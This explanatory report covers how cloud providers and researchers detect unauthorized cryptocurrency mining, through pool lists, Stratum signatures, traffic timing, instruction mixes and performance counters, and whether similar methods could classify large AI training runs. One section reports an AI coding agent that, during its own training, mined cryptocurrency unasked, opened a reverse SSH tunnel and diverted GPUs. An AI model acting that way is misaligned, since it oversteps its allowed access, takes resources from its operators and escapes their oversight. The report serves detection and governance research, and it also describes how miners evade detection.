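# Detecting unauthorized cryptocurrency mining in the cloud, and what it suggests about classifying AI training

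## Mining in the cloud and the idea of classifying AI training

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure own large data centers, where customers run programs on virtual machines. These behave like separate computers, although many of them may share one physical server. The provider runs them using its own software, the hypervisor, which sits beneath them. Because the provider bills by use, it has to know who holds each account and how many machines of each type the account runs. It usually doesn't need to know what the machines compute.

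Cryptocurrency mining is computing work that earns newly created digital coins. The large cloud providers restrict it in their contracts and run systems to detect it. Researchers in AI governance have more recently proposed that providers could also recognize the training of very large AI models. Mining is the natural precedent for that proposal because providers already try to distinguish it from their customers' other computing work.

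### How mining works

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments in a blockchain, a chain of data blocks in which each block contains a hash of the one before. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from any input by a formula, and even the smallest change to the input yields a completely different number. To add a block, a miner must find a version of it whose hash meets a difficulty target. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 42 research papers and 45 major attacks, describes this as trial and error, in which the miner increases a counter in the block, called the nonce, computes the hash, and tries again. The first machine to broadcast a valid hash collects the new coins and the transaction fees.

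Miners have no shortcut for finding a valid hash. If hashes are 256 bits long and must fall below a target T, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about T/2^256, regardless of earlier attempts, so a machine that has failed for a month is no closer to success than one that started a second ago. A miner's chance of finding the next block is therefore its share of the network's hashing power. If a network produces a block every two minutes on average and one rented server supplies a millionth of the hashing power, that server would find one block every two million minutes on average, or nearly four years.

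Few miners want to wait that long for an uncertain payment, so most join a mining pool, a server that distributes the work among many machines and shares the reward. The pool sends each machine a job containing the data for the current block and a target far easier to meet than the network's. When the machine finds a hash that meets the easier target, it submits the result, called a share. Almost all shares are useless to the network, but they prove to the pool that the machine has been hashing, because there is no way to produce them with less computation. Occasionally a share also meets the network's target. The pool then publishes the block, which names the pool as payee, and divides the reward according to the shares each machine has submitted. Most miners communicate with their pool using the Stratum protocol.

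A pool miner's income is proportional to the number of hashes it computes, so it runs at high load for as long as it can. It must also stay in contact with the pool, directly or through a relay, because its jobs expire. When anyone on the network finds a block, the next block must contain that block's hash, so further work on the old job earns nothing. The messages between miner and pool are short and infrequent, but they continue for as long as the mining does.

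Hardware determines which currency is worth mining. Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors (CPUs) to graphics processors (GPUs), then to reprogrammable chips, and finally to chips built only for hashing, which now dominate. A rented server cannot compete with those. Tekiner and colleagues explain, however, that Monero's designers first chose a hash function that relies on the processor's cache, the fast memory close to its computing cores, and later one called RandomX, which drove out the specialized chips and gave CPUs a marked advantage. An intruder who controls someone else's servers can thus earn something by mining Monero on the CPUs already in them. The payments are also hard to trace because Monero conceals who pays whom.

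### Two kinds of unwanted mining

Accounts of mining in the cloud often merge two situations that have little in common except the hashing. In the first, cryptojacking, somebody mines on another person's computers without permission, usually after a break-in. The customer is a victim and gets the bill. Tekiner and colleagues list several ways attackers get in, including unpatched software vulnerabilities and poorly secured installations of Docker and Kubernetes, two widely used tools for packaging programs and running them across many servers. They also describe cases involving insiders, such as several scientists at a Russian nuclear weapons research center who uploaded miners to its servers.

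In the second situation, terms-of-service mining, the account holder mines cryptocurrency in breach of the provider's contract, which forbids mining or requires prior approval. Mining itself is legitimate, and the offender may be a customer who never read the terms or someone who opened the account never intending to pay.

A detector that recognizes hashing cannot by itself distinguish cryptojacking from deliberate mining by the customer, yet the difference determines what a provider can do next. A victim of cryptojacking benefits from an alarm, and so has every reason to turn on monitoring, install the provider's security software inside the virtual machine, and check whether an unfamiliar program really is a miner. This last step is called confirmation, a second check that is independent of the detector and settles whether an alarm is real. A customer who is mining deliberately controls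 the machine and has every reason to refuse these steps. The provider must then rely on what it can observe from outside or beneath the virtual machine, the history of the account, and whatever rights its contract gives it.

In a post on its security blog, AWS warns that cryptojacking adds hundreds to thousands of dollars to a customer's costs and slows the customer's legitimate work. Organizations often notice only when the bill arrives or their systems run short of capacity. AWS also treats mining as a sign of a wider security problem, because an intruder who can install a miner can install a backdoor, read exposed data or move on to other systems in the same account.

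Attackers want to remain unnoticed because their revenue is proportional to the time a miner runs undetected. Tekiner and colleagues point out that this makes cryptojacking hard for conventional anti-malware tools to detect, since they are designed to spot harmful behavior. A miner only uses the processor and sends back hashes, so the tools commonly classify it as a demanding application.

Google Cloud said it would reimburse customers of its premium security tier for up to $1 million in costs from unauthorized mining, and a senior director, Jess Leroy, attributed the offer to the company's confidence in its detection (Weiss, 2023). The offer is good evidence that Google trusted its detectors but weaker evidence of how often they err, because a company can set its prices to cover a modest number of misses.

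With terms-of-service mining, the provider bears the loss. If the account holder never pays, the provider has given away electricity and machine time that it could have sold to someone else. Google has widened its protection against non-payment. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in contracts, found that since September Google may suspend customers who use a delayed form of payment, such as a bank transfer, if it reasonably judges that they may not pay. The change is not aimed at mining, but it could apply to a customer who runs machines at full load for a few weeks and disappears. Mining can also cause problems when the customer pays. When Microsoft introduced its first explicit rule against mining in December 2022, it said that mining can disrupt and impair the service for others, according to Neowin's *Microsoft bans crypto mining on its online services*.

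The best-known count of mining on compromised cloud machines comes from a Google security report of November 2021. Google reviewed 50 compromised instances (an instance is a single rented virtual machine) and found that 43 of them, or 86 percent, were mining, according to Aragon Research's *Google Cloud*. A Google report of September 2022 found mining in 65 percent of cases involving compromised cloud accounts, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. The drop may mean little, since one figure is for machines and the other for accounts, and the first sample is small. Both figures are also at least four years old. They cover only machines or accounts that Google already knew intruders had taken over, so they don't measure how common mining is among all the machines a provider runs.

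### The providers' contract clauses

All three large providers prohibit mining, and two have tightened their rules. The AWS service terms last updated on May 11, 2026 bar customers from using, or letting their own users use, "the Services to mine cryptocurrency" (AWS, 2026). The August 2025 version ended the same sentence with "without our prior written approval" (AWS, 2025). ConductAtlas' *Cryptocurrency Mining Prohibition* records the shorter wording in July 2026.

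According to the AWS blog post, applicants for approval stated their business case, the number of instances, the type of mining and their security measures. AWS monitored them afterwards, and they could not mine on promotional credits or the free tier. It is unclear whether AWS still grants approvals privately, but its terms no longer provide for them.

Microsoft's rules changed in the same way. In 2022 it prohibited mining "without prior Microsoft approval", as quoted by TechRadar, and BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* (2022) noted that this was not an outright ban. Microsoft's current acceptable use policy lists "to mine cryptocurrency" among the forbidden uses, with no exception. Microsoft may suspend service over a violation, normally after reasonable notice and only as far as necessary.

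Google Cloud has kept the exception. Its customers may not use the services "to engage in cryptocurrency mining without Google's prior written approval". According to its published change log, Google revised the surrounding section in October 2025 to cover its office software, but made no changes concerning mining up to June 2026.

The penalties in Google's contract closely follow the division between victim and offender. For an ordinary breach of its acceptable use policy, Google notifies the customer and allows 24 hours to correct the problem. It may suspend immediately when it suspects that an outsider has gained access to the account, or when the customer has breached the section that contains the mining rule. The first ground covers cryptojacking and the second covers terms-of-service mining, so Google can stop a suspected miner before it has worked out which kind it has found.

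One advantage of a flat ban is that the provider may act on every correct alarm, whether the miner is an intruder or the account holder. If customers can get approval to mine, the provider also has to check its records before it treats the mining as an offence.

### AI training and the proposal to recognize it

An AI model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its outputs. Training adjusts those parameters, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Large-scale training and inference both run in data centers full of AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic involved. A common measure of a training run's size is the number of elementary operations it performs, mostly multiplications and additions.

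Governments have used that number to decide which developers should report to them. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still a useful marker of scale. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak rate of a leading accelerator in 2023, would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips at that rate would need 116 days. A run of this size occupies a large installation for months, and a provider that hosts one will at least know that a customer is renting a great many accelerators.

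*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers use billing records and basic technical data, most of which they already hold, to determine what type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference. The same data would let providers estimate how much computing the work has used, and so whether a training run has passed a compute threshold.

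Heim and colleagues think this is probably feasible, though they count robustness against evasion among the unsolved problems. Their proposal, like mining detection, is a form of workload classification, which means deciding what kind of job a machine is running. Providers do not want miners at all, but they sell AI training as a service and normally welcome large training runs.

### Measuring a detector

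Any claim that a provider can recognize mining, or training, is a claim about errors. Four terms are enough to state it:

- Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.
- The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined.

A detector can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but poor precision if few machines are mining. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). If 100 of 100,000 virtual machines are mining, a detector with a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent flags 95 miners and 999 of the 99,900 other machines, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. A provider that suspended accounts on these alarms alone would mostly suspend innocent customers.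 Google's 43 out of 50 cannot serve as the base rate here because it is a share of machines already known to be compromised.

### The question

Mining detection is an appealing precedent for AI governance because of privacy. If providers can find miners by content-agnostic means, using outward behavior such as timing, traffic volume, power draw or utilization rather than reading code, data or messages, they might find large training runs the same way. But several deployed mining detectors do examine what runs inside the machine. One of them, which Google has offered since February 2022, scans the memory of customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor, according to Aragon Research. Could a cloud provider recognize a large AI training run as it recognizes mining, with an acceptable error rate and even when the customer is trying to hide it? How much of the customer's content would it have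 to inspect?

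## Detection from network traffic

A pool miner has to fetch jobs and return shares for as long as it runs, over a network that someone else operates. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu et al., 2025) describes traffic inspection as the main method most organizations use against mining, because a monitor at the network's entry and exit points covers every machine behind it.

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload, which carries all or part of a message. Encryption hides the payload but leaves the addresses readable, because routers use them to deliver the packet. It also does little to disguise the packet's size or timing. A provider can therefore look for miners by the addresses they contact, the text of their unencrypted messages, or the sizes and timing of their packets.

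### Lists of known pools

The simplest rule compares each address a machine contacts with a list of known pools and raises an alarm on a match. A variant checks names instead of addresses. Before connecting to a server by name, a machine normally asks a DNS resolver to translate the name into a numeric address, so whoever runs the resolver can see which name the machine asked for.

GuardDuty, an optional threat-detection service for AWS accounts, relies heavily on such matches. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* lists three inputs: network flow logs, DNS query logs and API logs. API logs record the commands a customer uses to create and configure machines, so they show account activity more than network traffic. GuardDuty takes its own copy of each stream, so customers get the analysis even if they have never set up flow logging. It extracts the fields it needs and discards the logs.

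A flow log summarizes network traffic but omits its contents. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record by default covers one flow (packets that share the same source, destination, port numbers and protocol) during one capture window. One of AWS's sample records, for a remote login, lists the two addresses, the ports, and a total of 54 packets and 8,855 bytes over 112 seconds. It also shows that the network accepted the connection, but not what anyone typed.

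AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* lists the alarms that GuardDuty raises about virtual machines. Three of them concern mining, and AWS rates all three as high severity:

- The machine contacts an IP address associated with cryptocurrency activity (from flow logs).
- The machine looks up a domain name associated with cryptocurrency activity (from DNS logs).
- The machine looks up a cryptocurrency-related domain with a low reputation (from DNS logs). A model scores the domain's characteristics for how likely it is to be malicious.

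These rules detect contact with cryptocurrency services, not hashing, and a machine that manages a company's digital wallet may make the same contacts as a miner. AWS therefore tells customers who do any blockchain work that the alarm may be expected, and recommends a suppression rule to silence it for that machine. The customer confirms whether the machine is mining, and a customer who is mining deliberately can dismiss the alarm or never turn GuardDuty on.

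GuardDuty also misses some traffic. Its flow-log alarms for virtual machines do not cover IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. It receives DNS queries only from machines that use AWS's resolvers, which is the default, and not from those that use OpenDNS, Google's resolver or the customer's own. AWS partly makes up for the missing DNS queries with medium-severity alarms for a machine that starts using an unfamiliar public resolver or starts encrypting its lookups. Those alarms also rely on flow logs, so they do not cover IPv6 either.

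Lists of mining pools also need to be kept up to date. AWS compiles its threat data from its own monitoring and from partners. A separate product, AWS Network Firewall, lets customers block traffic to "known harmful infrastructure", which AWS says includes mining pools, instead of only raising an alarm. The entries come partly from MadPot, a network of decoy servers that AWS runs to attract attackers, and AWS automatically removes inactive ones. A pool still can't appear on any list until someone notices it. Traffic to port numbers common among pools, such as 3333, is a clue AWS names that doesn't depend on a list (a port number identifies which of a server's services a message is for). The clue is weak on its own because a pool can use any port. Nearly a third of the pool addresses that Xi and colleagues found had more than one port open, and one had thirteen.

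Xi and colleagues measured how far public threat data lagged behind their detector by checking VirusTotal, a widely used service that collects security reports on files and internet addresses, for the 105 pool addresses the detector had found. VirusTotal had linked only 28.4 percent of them to mining before the detector did. It linked another 33.3 percent later, and it still showed no mining threat for the remaining 38.3 percent when the researchers submitted their paper. VirusTotal's address rating described 24 of the addresses as clean, though a manual check tied 12 of those to mining, for example through domain names containing "pool" or "xmr", the ticker symbol for Monero.

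Those percentages probably understate how well lists work, because commercial security systems on the same network had already blocked every pool they recognized. The 105 addresses are the ones those systems missed.

### Reading Stratum messages

A monitor that can read payloads can detect mining with a text search, without knowing the pool's address. Stratum messages are short texts in JSON, a common format of labelled fields, and most fit in a single packet. The miner opens a connection with a subscription request, after which the pool sends jobs, the miner submits shares and the pool confirms them. Each type of message uses distinctive keywords. A match leaves little doubt, since few other programs would send those words in that form.

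Firewalls and intrusion detection systems run such searches using signatures, which describe traffic known to be harmful. In July 2022, AWS added a category of signatures for coin-mining malware to its Network Firewall (AWS, 2022). Customers can turn on this category and read, copy or modify its rules. According to AWS's *Threat signature rule groups*, the signatures use the format of Suricata, an open-source traffic inspection program. Rules in this format can examine packet contents, which GuardDuty's flow logs do not contain.

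Searching every packet takes a lot of computing power. Xi and colleagues found that keyword scanning could not keep pace with all the traffic on a 10 Gbps (gigabits per second) link, and they scanned only connections that a faster method had already marked as suspicious.

The search fails on encrypted traffic. Stratum can run inside TLS, the encryption that secures web pages, and 17.6 percent of the mining connections that Xi and colleagues recorded did so. A monitor that read every packet could still have recognized more than four in five of the connections. The true share of encrypted mining on that network may have been lower, because the commercial systems were better at finding plain-text pools and had already blocked some of them.

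In TLS 1.2, the server sends its certificate before encryption begins. The certificate lists the domain names the server serves, and many intrusion detection systems search it for telltale words. But TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, and 69.2 percent of the pools behind the encrypted connections used TLS 1.3. Half of the pools that offered TLS 1.2 had no recognizable keyword in their domain names. If all the remaining pools used TLS 1.2, searching certificates would have exposed only about 15 percent of the encrypted pools.

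Xi and colleagues measured how long mining continued on the campus despite its commercial systems, counting the days from when they first saw a pool until connections to it stopped. The average was five days for plain-text mining and nineteen for encrypted mining. The commercial systems missed thirteen pools completely, most of which avoided detection by using encryption. Half of these pools stayed active for 26 days or longer, and one for 98.

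Reading Stratum messages is content inspection in the ordinary sense, because the monitor has to search everyone's unencrypted messages to find the few that come from miners.

### Packet sizes and timing

Mining traffic follows a repeating pattern that encryption leaves mostly intact. In Xi and colleagues' example, the pool sends a new job in a 302-byte packet, and the miner's machine acknowledges it with 66 bytes. The miner then sends a share in 217 bytes, and the pool replies with a 66-byte acknowledgement and a 105-byte confirmation, which the miner acknowledges. The miner then sends another share, and the cycle repeats for hours.

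Message sizes vary with the currency and mining program, but messages of the same type keep the same size within one connection. A faster machine submits shares more often, and the pool sends new jobs as the blockchain grows. Network delay barely affects the timing, because packets spend milliseconds in transit, while the waits between messages reflect computing time and last seconds. The order of messages varies least, since a confirmation follows a submission whatever the currency, hardware or pool.

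Earlier detectors used parts of this rhythm. MineHunter checks whether packets tend to arrive soon after a cryptocurrency's network produces a new block. CJ-Sniffer compares the delays between incoming packets with known mining patterns. IoT-Light and Crypto-Aegis calculate summary statistics, such as average size and delay, over groups of packets and train a classifier on them. Xi and colleagues' MineShark keeps the whole sequence in order.

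MineShark divides each connection into windows of fifty packets. It converts each window into a grid of numbers with four rows, two for the sizes of outgoing and incoming packets and two for the delays before them. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that can recognize a local pattern wherever it appears in a grid, then scores the window, and a score above 2 marks it as mining. The model doesn't score connections too short to fill a window. Fifty packets worked best among the window sizes tested, which went up to 400.

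Xi and colleagues tested all five systems, first on ordinary mining traffic and then on mining traffic sent through relays (proxies) that change the size or timing of packets. None of the trained systems had proxied traffic in their training data.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary mining | False-positive rate | Recall, mining through proxies | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJ-Sniffer | 84.4% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
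| MineHunter | 76.5% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 9.2% |
| IoT-Light | 98.9% | 3.2% | 89.7% | 85.2% |
| Crypto-Aegis | 87.9% | 0.7% | 67.0% | 0.7% |
| MineShark | 94.8% | 0.3% | 97.3% | 0.3% |

IoT-Light detected more of the ordinary miners than MineShark did, but it was about ten times as likely to flag a connection that wasn't mining. Its collapse in the proxy test is weak evidence against using average packet sizes and delays to detect mining, because Xi and colleagues traced it to the way IoT-Light converts measurements into integers, which changes with the composition of the test data. They also had to rebuild the rival detectors CJ-Sniffer and Crypto-Aegis from the published descriptions, and their versions may not perform as well as the originals. The ordinary mining data came from only 75 connections, although these lasted 51,068 minutes in total and covered hardware from a Raspberry Pi, a tiny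 hobbyist computer, to GPU servers.

The researchers then added proxied mining and traffic from their own campus to the training data, which raised MineShark's recall to 98.9 percent and lowered its false-positive rate to 0.1 percent. Recall was still 90.5 percent when they distorted the mining traffic with dummy packets, padding and split packets. However, their test sets held equal amounts of mining and other traffic, while mining is a tiny fraction of the traffic on a real network.

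### MineShark on a campus network

From March 1 to December 31, 2023, Xi and colleagues ran MineShark on a copy of the traffic between their university campus and the internet. The 10 Gbps link carried about 7 Gbps on average, with 3.2 million connections open at a time. Traffic at that rate produces about 10,000 fifty-packet windows every second. Storing it for later analysis was not feasible because a full link would fill a terabyte in about 13 minutes. MineShark instead analyzed the traffic as it passed, using five processor cores and one consumer graphics card, and lost 0.2 percent of it.

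MineShark treats a connection as suspicious if even one window of its traffic resembles mining. At this scale, this sensitive rule produces on the order of a hundred thousand false alarms a day, so most of MineShark's design concerns how to handle alarms after they are raised.

MineShark first scans up to twenty packets of the suspicious connection for Stratum keywords, which is enough to identify most plain-text cases. It then groups suspicious connections by the outside address they lead to. A popular website receives so many visits from the campus that a window of fifty packets occasionally looks like mining by chance, whereas a connection to a mining pool looks like mining in window after window. MineShark therefore calls a suspicious connection harmless if only one of its windows was positive, and dismisses an address when more than 90 percent of the suspicious connections to it are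 harmless. For almost all of the addresses that the researchers had labelled benign, every suspicious connection counted as harmless, while 98 percent of the addresses labelled risky fell below the threshold.

This filter automatically removed over 99.3 percent of the false alarms and left about 100 suspicious addresses a day. MineShark ranks the remaining addresses by how long their connections last, their average score for resemblance to mining, and how many campus machines visit them at about the same time. Mining connections lasted 1.9 hours on average, whereas 74 percent of suspicious connections ended within ten minutes. The average score of mining connections was 13.8, well above the threshold of 2. No more than two campus machines ever mined at the same pool simultaneously, whereas over 80 percent of benign addresses had more than two visitors.

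In the last step, active probing, MineShark contacts the suspected pool itself, imitating mining software, and asks for service. If the server replies as a pool would, this confirms that it is one. A server that doesn't reply may still be a pool, since the probe may have used the wrong port or message format. In one case, a server did not answer the first probe because the researchers had made an error in their encryption settings. Its domain name belonged to a group already on their blocklist, so MineShark tried again on the ports that a related pool had used, and the server responded.

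Active probing matters most for encrypted mining, where there is no readable text to check. MineShark ranked 43 pools with encrypted mining in the top 4 percent of its list on the day each was discovered, and probing could then confirm them. Neither step required reading a campus user's messages. Probing works because a pool is a server that accepts connections from strangers, and a customer training an AI model on rented machines needs no such server.

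Xi and colleagues report that over the ten months, MineShark found 105 pools, all before the commercial systems running alongside it did. The setup nearly guaranteed that result, because the commercial systems blocked each pool they recognized, leaving MineShark no traffic to analyze. Nobody knows how many pools the commercial systems found first. Nobody can calculate MineShark's recall on the campus either, because that would require a count of all the mining there, including any that no system detected.

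The number of alarms is easier to measure, and it was higher in use than laboratory tests suggested. On July 13, 2023, Xi and colleagues installed a retrained model that had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent in offline tests. It raised alarms on 2.2 percent of the traffic it judged, up from 0.2 percent for the model it replaced. Since mining makes up so little of the traffic, nearly all of those alarms must have been false, but the number of pools discovered tripled. A system that can dismiss false alarms with little computation can accept many more of them in order to miss less mining, and the researchers estimate that one processor core could dismiss over 500,000 a day. Two rival systems, Crypto-Aegis and IoT-Light, would have needed more capacity than that, because their retrained versions raised alarms on over 30 percent of sampled campus traffic. Neither had an automatic way to check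 them.

Recall also suffered from the gap between test data and real traffic. The model found 98.9 percent of mining in the laboratory, but 82.3 percent after the researchers added newly captured campus mining to the test. After several rounds of retraining on such captures, recall recovered to 93.3 percent, but the false-positive rate rose to 0.7 percent. This kind of detector needs a steady supply of confirmed cases for retraining, which MineShark gets from its own filter and probes. The researchers updated the model about every six weeks.

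Most of what reached MineShark's final stage was not mining. Filtering left around 100 suspicious addresses a day, many of which would have been repeats from earlier days, and MineShark found about one new pool every three days.

These results come from a campus network, and clouds differ in ways that affect the method. A cloud customer can start hundreds of machines that all mine at the same pool, which would reverse the meaning of one of MineShark's ranking measures. Business servers also keep many long, regular connections open to one another, and these may resemble mining more closely than a student's web browsing does. Traffic volume is a smaller obstacle. MineShark handled 92 Gbps in a stress test on a single server, though a large provider's total traffic is far greater. To use MineShark's approach, a provider would also have to record the size and time of individual packets, because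 GuardDuty's flow logs give totals for each capture window, which don't preserve the order of packets.

MineShark is only partly content-agnostic. Its model uses only packet sizes and times, which the system overwrites in memory as new packets arrive, but its keyword scan reads payloads. When the scan found a match, MineShark stored 100 raw packets. The university's security staff insisted on confirming mining by hand and could examine these packets. The researchers obtained approval from the campus IT center and an ethics board, and they removed login traffic beforehand.

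### Mining by an AI agent during its own training

In one recent case, network detection exposed mining by an AI agent in training, rather than by an intruder or a dishonest customer. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the development of the agent, ROME, which writes software by running commands on a computer. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the training process adjusts its parameters to favor the attempts that score well.

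Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were traffic patterns consistent with mining. The team took this for an ordinary security incident, either a badly configured network rule or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

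The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had not been asked to mine cryptocurrency, and none of its tasks required it. The team also found that the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer in, and had diverted GPUs from training to mining.

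The firewall flagged the traffic but could not have identified who was responsible, since an intruder, an employee and the agent itself would all have produced traffic from the same servers. The team needed its own logs to identify the agent, and it had every reason to check them, as a victim of cryptojacking would. *Let It Flow* does not explain which rule the firewall applied, so it is unclear whether an address list, a signature or a traffic pattern revealed the mining. Network monitoring had an advantage here because GPUs in a training cluster are supposed to be busy. Heavy use alone would have attracted little attention, but a training server has no ordinary reason to contact a mining pool.

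## Detection from inside and beneath the virtual machine

A miner can encrypt its messages to the pool or send them through a relay, but it still has to compute hashes on the rented machine. Providers and researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the computation. Some run inside the virtual machine, while others work from the hypervisor, which can measure the virtual machine's resource use and read its memory without installing anything in it.

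### Why a busy processor proves little

The most obvious sign of mining is a constantly busy processor. Providers can measure this with little overhead, because the hypervisor allots each virtual machine its time on the physical processors and can record how much each machine uses. But many legitimate customers also run their machines at full load for days to render films, simulate molecules or train AI models, so a rule based on heavy use alone would flag them too.

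Such a rule also misses miners that limit their own CPU use, a tactic called throttling. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran throttled mining malware alongside ordinary server software, such as web servers and databases. Some of the miners used no more of the CPU than the server software did.

Park and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier detector that flags any program using more than 10 percent of the CPU. Its recall averaged 74 percent for one group of mining malware and 68 percent for another. A lower limit would catch more miners, but a moderately busy web server can already exceed 10 percent.

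A second rebuilt detector used a neural network to learn patterns in CPU use over time. Park and colleagues measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The score was 98 percent when the miners used half or three quarters of the CPU, but 33 percent when they used a quarter or less.

### The instruction mix of hashing

A processor carries out a program as a series of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. Most programs use a varied mix of instructions, which changes as they move from one task to another. A miner instead repeats the same calculation for as long as it runs, and the common hash functions make heavy use of three operations that scramble bits. An exclusive-or (XOR) compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they differ. A shift moves the bits left or right, and a rotation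 does the same but puts the bits that fall off one end back on at the other.

Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues, in *An Application Agnostic Defense Against the Dark Arts of Cryptojacking*, measured how unusual this mix is. They ran hash functions and a standard set of benchmark programs for a billion instructions each. SHA-2, the family that includes Bitcoin's hash function, used 170 million XORs, and SHA-3, whose core was part of an earlier Monero hash function, used 337 million. None of the benchmarks, which included a compiler and a weather model, used more than about 42 million. The difference was even larger for right rotations. SHA-2 used 89 million and SHA-3 used 33 million, but no benchmark used more than 15 in total.

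Working miners were just as easy to distinguish. In one hour, Monero mining executed 342 billion XOR, shift and rotation instructions. About twenty desktop applications, each run for an hour, executed fewer than 14 billion combined. Wallet programs, which store and send cryptocurrency without mining it, executed 0.6 to 1.4 billion each. Counting instructions can therefore distinguish a wallet from a miner, which GuardDuty's address lists cannot do.

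Lachtar and colleagues proposed a processor that adds up these three types of instruction for each program, and an operating system that raises an alarm when a program exceeds 2.5 billion in a minute. Monero mining at full speed reached 5.7 billion, so a miner would have to run at less than 44 percent of that speed to avoid an alarm. In tests with 153 applications and benchmarks, this limit detected Monero and Zcash mining every time, with a false-positive rate below 2 percent. The false alarms came only from cryptographic functions running continuously. A cloud server that encrypts large backups might do that every night, though few desktop users would.

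The design also requires a change to the processor, which Lachtar and colleagues tested in a simulator, so a provider couldn't use it on the servers it already owns.

### Signatures from performance counters

A detector can also use the hardware performance counters already built into processors. They count events such as instructions executed and cache misses, which occur when a program needs data that is not in the cache and must be fetched from slower memory. Engineers normally use these counters to find out why a program is slow. Reading them takes very little computing power, and the counts contain none of the program's data.

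MineGuard, a research tool from 2017, applied these counters to mining in the cloud. It compares a machine's counts with a signature for each mining algorithm and covers both CPU and GPU miners. Its developers designed it to monitor whole groups of virtual machines without changes to the provider's infrastructure. Virtualization disturbs the counts, so they measured this noise and made the detector account for it. They reported a detection rate of about 99.7 percent and an overhead below 0.01 percent.

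A tool with a high detection rate can still flag many innocent machines. Lachtar and colleagues argue that MineGuard is prone to false positives because it relies on general counters, such as accesses to the processor's last-level cache, that have no particular connection to hashing. A processor's cores also share that cache, so one program can distort the counts for another. These objections are reasonable, but Lachtar and colleagues designed a competing method and did not report testing MineGuard.

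Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tested counter signatures on two laptops. They mined eleven cryptocurrencies, each with a different hash algorithm, and ran eleven other programs. Most of these other programs were demanding, including 3D rendering, video encoding, a molecular simulation, a video game and a machine-learning algorithm. While each program ran, they recorded counts of 28 types of event ten times a second for 30 seconds. The operating system kept some of these counts, such as how often it switched between programs.

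They reduced the 8,400 readings in each recording to 336 statistics, such as the average and variance of each event. They made 50 recordings of every program, which came to 1,100 recordings per laptop. They trained a classifier on nine tenths of these, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

The better classifier, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right 100 percent of the time on one laptop and 99.9 percent on the other. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well as thirty-second ones. A separate classifier identified which currency was being mined almost 99 percent of the time, partly because the mining algorithms use different parts of the machine most heavily.

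Gangwal and colleagues also trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on others, and its accuracy stayed above 99 percent. These programs handle messages and results differently, but they all have to compute the same hash function.

The test was easier than detection in a cloud would be. Eleven programs represented everything that customers might run, and recordings of the same eleven appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers ran each program by itself, restarted the laptop before each recording and left out the start-up phase. With only 550 recordings of non-mining programs per laptop, the true false-positive rate could still be about half a percent even if none of them had caused a false alarm. The machine-learning program in the set was a small decision-tree algorithm running on a CPU, so the test offers no evidence about whether counters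 can separate mining from the training of large neural networks.

Signatures also depend on the hardware. A signature recorded on one laptop worked on another with the same processor but not on one with a different processor, even though both were Intel laptop chips. A provider would therefore need signatures for every processor model in its data centers. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable because manufacturers release only a limited number of models. They make a similar argument about new currencies, whose algorithms become public before mining begins, leaving time to record a signature. Monero has since created such a case by replacing CryptoNight, the algorithm in their test, with RandomX.

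They predicted that a miner could evade the classifier only by giving up income. It could slow down or run other computations alongside the mining to distort the counts, and either would reduce its hashing. They assumed that attackers want to maximize hashing and did not test miners that try to hide. But an intruder pays nothing for the machine, so a miner that runs at half speed and stays unnoticed three times as long earns 50 percent more than one at full speed.

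Performance counters have done worse at detecting malware in general. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale*, ran 962 harmful and 962 harmless programs and trained six kinds of classifier on the counts. Five had F1 scores between 75 and 85 percent, and the sixth scored 14 percent. Mining is probably easier to detect, because a miner has to repeat one calculation, whereas malware programs have little in common except their purpose. These results are still a reason to be cautious about near-perfect scores from a test with only eleven harmless programs.

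### Watching system calls

CryptoGuard, the detector Park and colleagues built, monitors system calls instead. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for something the program cannot do by itself, such as opening a file, sending data over a network or giving up its turn on the processor.

Mining malware makes some of these requests unusually often. Several families, including those based on the open-source mining program XMRig, repeatedly make a call that gives up the program's turn on the processor. These calls hold down the miner's CPU use so that it looks idle, but the calls themselves can be detected. Another family, Sysrv, mostly makes a call that sets how the program responds to signals, such as an instruction to stop.

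CryptoGuard installs an agent, a small monitoring program, in each virtual machine or physical host. The agent uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run safely inside the kernel. Recording every call by every program would take too much memory, so CryptoGuard works in two stages.

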